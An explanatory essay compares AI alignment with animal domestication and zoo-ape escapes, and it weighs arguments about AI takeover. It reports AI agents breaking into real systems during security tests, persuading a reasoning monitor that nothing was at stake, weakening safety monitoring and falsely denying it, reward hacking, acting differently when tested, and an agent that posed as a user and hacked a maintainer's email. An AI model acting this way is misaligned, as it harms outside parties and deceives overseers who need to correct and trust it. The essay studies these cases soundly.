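As of late 2026, the best AI models are better than the people who train them at parts of mathematics and programming. They can also outperform researchers at some kinds of alignment work. Chen and colleagues invited 28 experienced safety researchers to propose ways of fixing particular kinds of misbehaviour, and Claude's best methods outscored theirs on all seven kinds that the researchers tackled. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour on average, and the researchers' closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison was uneven, because each researcher had at most eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while Claude made more than 150 attempts.

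Models have probably pulled ahead in mathematics and programming because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. This lets a model learn from reliable marks even when its trainers could not have produced the answer. The Bank of England's inflation target lets ministers direct economists in much the same way. It is harder to mark a model on whether it is honest or careful.

These models mostly do what people ask, or companies would hardly give them so much work. There is also some evidence that the worst failures are rare. After discovering that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from testing and training. It found four such incidents and nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). But the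 search looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, so it would have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Break-ins during security tests

In each of the four incidents, the model was supposed to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into other people's systems but stopped when it realised the systems were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

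Anthropic first attributed the incident to an honest mistake, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised this in only 1% of its steps. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since.

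Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The models seem to have given too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the people it might hurt. That is a failure of alignment, but it didn't depend on the models being smarter than their makers, who could see what had gone wrong by reading the records afterwards.

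The configuration mistake does not fully explain such behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic says that safeguards it uses on released models, but had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's tests before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

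OpenAI's staff had a warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff decided there was no need to stop the test. Another team had noticed the message board a month earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as a common problem in training. It also warns that persistence, though valuable, can make misalignment worse.

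In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases that are harder to explain as carelessness. According to ABC News, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. By June 2026, the register *Documented AI Agent Incidents* already listed 25 cases in which an agent had knowingly exceeded its task and acted deceptively. None of those cases involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence.

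Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these disclosures. OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, a company that looks harder for misalignment or publishes more of what it finds will appear to have worse models.

### What people still do better

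Current models are a precedent for shaping a mind that is more capable in some abilities, but not yet in all. People still choose the training data, decide which version to release, and can switch a model off. They can also usually work out what a model did, given enough time and help from other models. Anthropic needed several weeks and a lot of help from Claude to understand a few runs that each lasted 10 to 34 hours. This will get harder as runs get longer and the models' work becomes more difficult to follow.

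The training depends on people or computers being able to score the model's output, on human text that already contains most of the behaviour people want, and on the model having no strong reason to resist. It fails when the scores reward the wrong thing, as with the agents that raised their scores by cheating, or when the model faces a situation its trainers never thought to test.

Whether this kind of training would still work on a student that understood it is partly a question about today's models, which already know a good deal about how people train and test them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 in the ordinary way, it admitted 13% of the time that it might be causing real harm. It admitted this 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. In a simulated repeat of the incident, newer Claude models did harm much less often, and only after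 stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The repeat therefore can't show how they would behave if they thought the harm was real.

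## Whether evidence from less capable minds carries over

No horse or hawk understands its training as well as today's AI models understand theirs, so it is fair to ask whether animals can teach anyone much about such models, let alone about more capable ones. There are roughly three positions:

- Evidence from minds below human level is irrelevant above it.
- It is weak evidence, because some of the same mechanisms may persist in more intelligent minds.
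- It is good evidence up to some level of intelligence, which may be well above the human one.

The argument against using this evidence is that something important changes once a mind can understand what its trainers are doing. A knot that has held a thousand cows may not hold a person, and testing it on a thousand more cows would not show whether it will. But anyone who dismisses the sheepdog as evidence that alignment can work must also dismiss the gorilla as evidence that it will fail, which leaves only theory. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which defends a very pessimistic view of alignment, concedes that people are basically right to distrust great confidence about something that has never happened, unless someone addresses that distrust directly.

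Some mechanisms turn up in very different minds, which supports the view that animals provide some evidence, though weak. An ox that misbehaves until its teamster sends it back to pasture has found a fault in the way people reward it, and so has an AI agent that raises its score without doing the work. More capable systems will probably find such faults too, since a clever agent can usually find any loophole that a less clever one found. Failures like this should therefore carry over better than successes, which may depend on the animal's ignorance, as Conroy thought his success with his first oxen did.

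### Breeding people to be friendly

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks a version of the evidence may carry over to minds much more capable than ours. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he calls natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately, and considers animal breeding a better one. He thinks that if humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to be corrected), they would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

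Nobody has tried this, but animal experiments give it a little support. According to *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, silver foxes selected for low fear of people changed within a few generations, and similar experiments on mink, rats and chickens had similar results. However, an animal with little fear of people is not necessarily corrigible, as hand-reared stags show.

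Much of the argument depends on who runs the programme. Suppose the breeders also select for intelligence, choosing parents who score ten points above average, and half of that advantage is heritable. Each generation then averages five points more than the last. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the average person scores 50 points more than at the start. The original breeders could hardly judge such people, but they don't have to, because the smartest friendly members of the ninth generation do the judging. Christiano's argument therefore relies on a chain of shapers, each close in ability to those it shapes, instead of one weak shaper. The breeders may even be cleverer than most of the children they are selecting, so the argument is about how to avoid needing a weak mind to shape a much stronger one.

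Christiano expects AI developers to keep training models as the models' intelligence gradually rises, so that good behaviour never has to carry over across a sudden jump in intelligence. But the developers' own intelligence stays the same, so AI models would eventually have to take over the training. Christiano is most optimistic about training in which the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour, gets smarter along with the model. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 could be one step in this process.

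A chain of minds, each shaping the next, can also drift even if every step succeeds. Each generation of English speakers has understood its parents, yet few people today can read *Beowulf* in the original without lessons. If each generation of breeders judged friendliness by its own standards, it might pass on something slightly different, and nobody from the first generation would be left to object to the accumulated change.

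### Objections to the breeding argument

Yudkowsky had attacked chains like this in an earlier debate with Christiano. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years, so the first AI in the chain would already have to be dangerously smart to build its successor. He also compared the idea to voters electing slightly smarter representatives, who elect smarter ones in turn. In his view, if people don't know how to keep politicians honest, they won't learn it by adding layers. Christiano replied that plenty of algorithms keep working as their inputs grow. He thought there was a more than one in three chance that alignment works this way, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it doesn't.

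Yudkowsky's proposal, like Christiano's, would narrow the gap in intelligence between the shaper and the mind being shaped. He wants humanity to back off from AI and make people more intelligent before continuing.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book compares AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who had more children but produced people who use contraception. A critic on the forum LessWrong quoted Christiano's passage about breeding and asked what MIRI's reply was, having found none in the book's online material.

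A MIRI staff member answered, stressing that the view was personal and that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be lukewarm about it. Tigers are bright orange because their prey have trouble telling orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but left them a colour that is obvious to people. The staff member argued that AI developers also select only on what they can see, and don't know what they can't see. Dog breeders have an easier job because they start with an animal they know well, yet they still produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe.

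The critic replied that training gives developers much more control than breeding does, since they can supply billions of examples of what they want. Breeders could never get a dog to speak perfect English, for example. The critic also cited evidence that separate training runs tend to produce similar models, so the results may be less arbitrary than the tiger example suggests. The critic still agreed that superintelligence is terrifying, and that people could not just look over the data once AI models were training one another too fast for anyone to follow.

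The tiger example is a good objection to relying on a single breeder with a permanent blind spot. It is a weaker objection to a chain of breeders, because a later one with better eyesight might notice the orange, though it would also have to be friendly enough to report it.

Another objection is that friendly people already exist, so the breeders would only have to make them more common, whereas nobody has a friendly superintelligence to start from. Candidates could also hide their aims until selection was over, a risk that Boudry and Friederich raised about AI and that Christiano accepts. A person would struggle to hide their aims from relatives and neighbours for decades, but an AI model may only have to do so for a few months before its developers release it.

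### Christiano's warning in 2026

In 2022 Christiano already thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and, Field reports, "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems making the decisions that people make now, with anyone who wanted to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

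This is compatible with the breeding argument. His imaginary breeders work carefully and can wait a whole generation to see how people turn out. AI companies have much less time. In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer while they are rapidly improving one another. Each system would again shape the next, but many such steps might happen within a few months, leaving little time for anybody to notice one that went wrong.

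### Whether cleverer animals are harder to control

If control got steadily harder as animals got more intelligent, the trend might give some idea of what to expect above the human level. At first sight there is such a trend. A farmer can manage hundreds of sheep with fences and a dog, a horse needs individual training, an elephant needs chains and a mahout, and zoos generally keep adult chimpanzees behind barriers. But these animals differ in much more than intelligence:

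| | Adult weight | Lifespan | Social life | Domesticated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 45–100 kg | 10–12 years | Flocks | Yes |
| Horse | 400–600 kg | 25–30 years | Small bands | Yes |
| Asian elephant | 3–6 tonnes (bulls) | 60 years or more | Families of cows; bulls more loosely | No |
| Chimpanzee | 40–60 kg | 40 years or more | Large groups in which males compete for rank | No |

Strength explains some of the trend from sheep to elephants, but not the last step to chimpanzees, which weigh about as much as sheep. Lifespan matters because an old elephant has had decades to learn about its handlers, whereas farmers send most lambs to slaughter within a year. Larger brains also take longer to mature, according to *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, so people may spend years with a manageable young ape before they have to handle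 an adult. Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, was fairly calm when he arrived at age five. By 17 he was so aggressive that he killed the only other male, whose life he had once saved by untangling a rope, Scientific American reports.

The effects of intelligence are also hard to separate from those of social life. *Goats excel at learning and remembering a highly novel cognitive task* cites evidence that social species tend to have larger brains than solitary ones in several groups of mammals. A social animal may be easier to lead, because it follows others, or harder to live with, because it wants to dominate them. So if clever animals attack their keepers more often, the reason could be their interest in rank rather than their intelligence. The behavior of the home-raised chimpanzees also had too many possible causes to single one out.

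Domestication is the hardest of these to separate from intelligence, because the two species that are probably cleverest are also the two that people never domesticated. Other animals weaken the trend. People have never domesticated zebras, which can hardly be much cleverer than horses, but they keep millions of goats, which learn an unfamiliar task quickly and remember it. A more helpful comparison would be between animals of the same species, age and sex, to see whether the ones that do best on problem-solving tests also give their keepers the most trouble.

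### Smaller brains in domestic animals

Domestication may also have made animals less intelligent. *Wild genius*, a study of guinea pigs, reports that domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives in every species researchers had examined except the house mouse. The usual explanation is that people feed domestic animals, protect them from predators and help them find mates, so natural selection no longer favours a brain that uses so much energy.

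If the smaller brains of domestic animals make them less intelligent, domestication would have succeeded partly by reducing the animals' abilities, which would be little use to AI developers trying to build more capable systems. But researchers disagree about what the shrinkage means, partly because it depends on how they measure it. According to *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, farm mink have braincases up to 29% smaller than those of wild mink, relative to skull length. Fur farmers had probably bred them to be larger, and their braincases had not grown as much as the rest of their bodies. The descendants of escaped mink became smaller while their braincases stayed about the same size, so their relative brain size largely recovered. *Wild genius*, however, says that heavier bodies do not explain the smaller brains of domestic animals generally.

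Dogs are another disputed case. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* compares them with other members of the dog family and finds that dogs' small brains are not exceptional. It also cites a warning that recent breeds may differ from their ancestors in ways unrelated to early domestication.

It also matters which parts of the brain changed. One hypothesis is that selection for a particular behaviour changes the regions that produce it, and another is that the whole brain grows or shrinks together. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, are a useful test because researchers bred them only for low fear of people. Their brain composition changed, and so did the way they remembered frightening events. A less fearful bird is easier to handle but not necessarily worse at solving problems.

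### The orangutan who hid a wire

The animal ability that matters most to a keeper is understanding what the keeper does and planning around it, so general intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure. A goat, for example, can be good at getting food out of a box without being any trouble to its owner.

The most famous example is Fu Manchu, an orangutan at the Henry Doorly Zoo in Omaha, Nebraska. In Radiolab's *Fu Manchu* (2010), Jerry Stones, who supervised the keepers, recalls finding five orangutans in the trees near the elephant building. They had climbed down into the dry moat around their enclosure and gone through a furnace room whose door was normally locked. Stones blamed the keepers, and when the orangutans got out the same way about a week later, he threatened to fire somebody.

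A few days later, keepers hiding behind a hill saw Fu Manchu open the door himself. They found some sticks nearby, and from then on they searched the enclosure every morning before letting the orangutans out. A week or two later, the animals were in the trees again. Stones then noticed something shining at the corner of Fu Manchu's mouth, which was a piece of wire about four inches long, bent to fit between his lower lip and gum. He had been pushing it between the door and the frame to pull back the latch.

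Stones told the story some forty years later, and accounts disagree on details such as the date. He remembers 1966 or 1967, while Neme's *Orangutan Houdini Author's Note* gives October 1968. The primatologist Rob Shumaker told Radiolab that he could not prove Fu Manchu meant to deceive anyone, though he had no doubt of it. A sceptic could say that Fu Manchu had simply learned that wires disappear when keepers see them. Either way, the keepers' searches failed because he kept the wire where they didn't look.

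Ken Allen, an orangutan at the San Diego Zoo, kept escaping. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist*, staff discovered how he did it only when a keeper dressed as a visitor and hid behind some rocks. Ken Allen braced his hands and feet against opposite walls of the moat and climbed out. Orangutans live mostly alone in the wild, so an animal does not seem to need an especially social life to learn how to get around its keepers.

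### Santino's stones

The evidence on Santino is better because researchers recorded it. *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (Osvath, 2009) describes how Santino gathered stones from the moat around his island and threw them at visitors hours later. Keepers discovered this in 1997, when they found five piles along the shore facing the public. The next year he also began breaking pieces off the concrete. He was calm while collecting the stones and agitated while throwing them, so Osvath argued that the chimpanzee was preparing for a mood he was not yet in.

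Valérie Dufour, who studies animal cognition, was not convinced, pointing out in Ghose's *Plotting chimps?* that nobody had recorded how the habit began. Santino might at first have thrown whatever was nearest and then gradually learned that it helped to have stones on that side of the island. ENN reports that Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, made a similar criticism.

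*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) reports observations of Santino from the start of the 2010 season. On the first day he made three threatening displays, and each time the guide moved the visitors back before he could throw. About three hours later he strolled towards them with concrete in his hand, stopped to eat an apple out of the water, and then threw the concrete. The next day, after two more failures, he fetched a heap of hay, put it close to the visitors' area and hid projectiles under it. When the group returned an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay and threw without warning.

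Over the season the researchers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them hidden under hay or behind logs and a rock. They also recorded how he behaved before throwing or trying to throw:

| Projectiles | Throws or attempts | Preceded by a display |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 8 | 7 |
| Hidden | 8 | 0 |

This answers part of Dufour's criticism, because the researchers saw what was almost certainly the first hay pile. But the evidence still comes from only one chimpanzee, and the 46 projectiles are not 46 separate decisions, since he could put down several at once. Osvath and Karvonen also say that he need not have had any idea what visitors were thinking. He could have learned that people back away from things in their line of sight and predicted their behaviour from that. Psychologists call this behaviour reading, as opposed to mind reading, and it was enough to take away the visitors' warning.

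### What planning defeats

This sort of planning defeats any method that depends on the animal behaving the same way when nobody is watching. It also defeats searches of the places where people expect to find things. Warning signs fail too if the animal can suppress them, as Santino could with his display, though a bull elephant can't stop his glands from leaking.

Methods that did not depend on the apes' ignorance worked better. Neme reports that Fu Manchu twisted off padlocks until the zoo bought stronger ones and covered them with steel plates. Once he lost the wire, he could no longer get out, according to Omaha Magazine's *monkeying around* (2016). Santino could not hit people whom the guide had moved out of range, or stop the researchers from clearing away his stones every evening. Secret observation also worked in Omaha and San Diego, at least while the ape did not know about it.

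AI may be hard to observe secretly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can tell when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour. Strong barriers are also less reliable when the planner can get outside help, which Fu Manchu could not. According to Field, Christiano described a UK safety evaluation in which a Claude agent had posted malicious code and a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

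But if an animal does not want to leave, being able to open the door gives it no reason to go. Neme reports that after an escape, Fu Manchu would typically sit by the building and wait for his keepers. He may have been attached to them, frightened of the rest of the zoo, or waiting to be fed.
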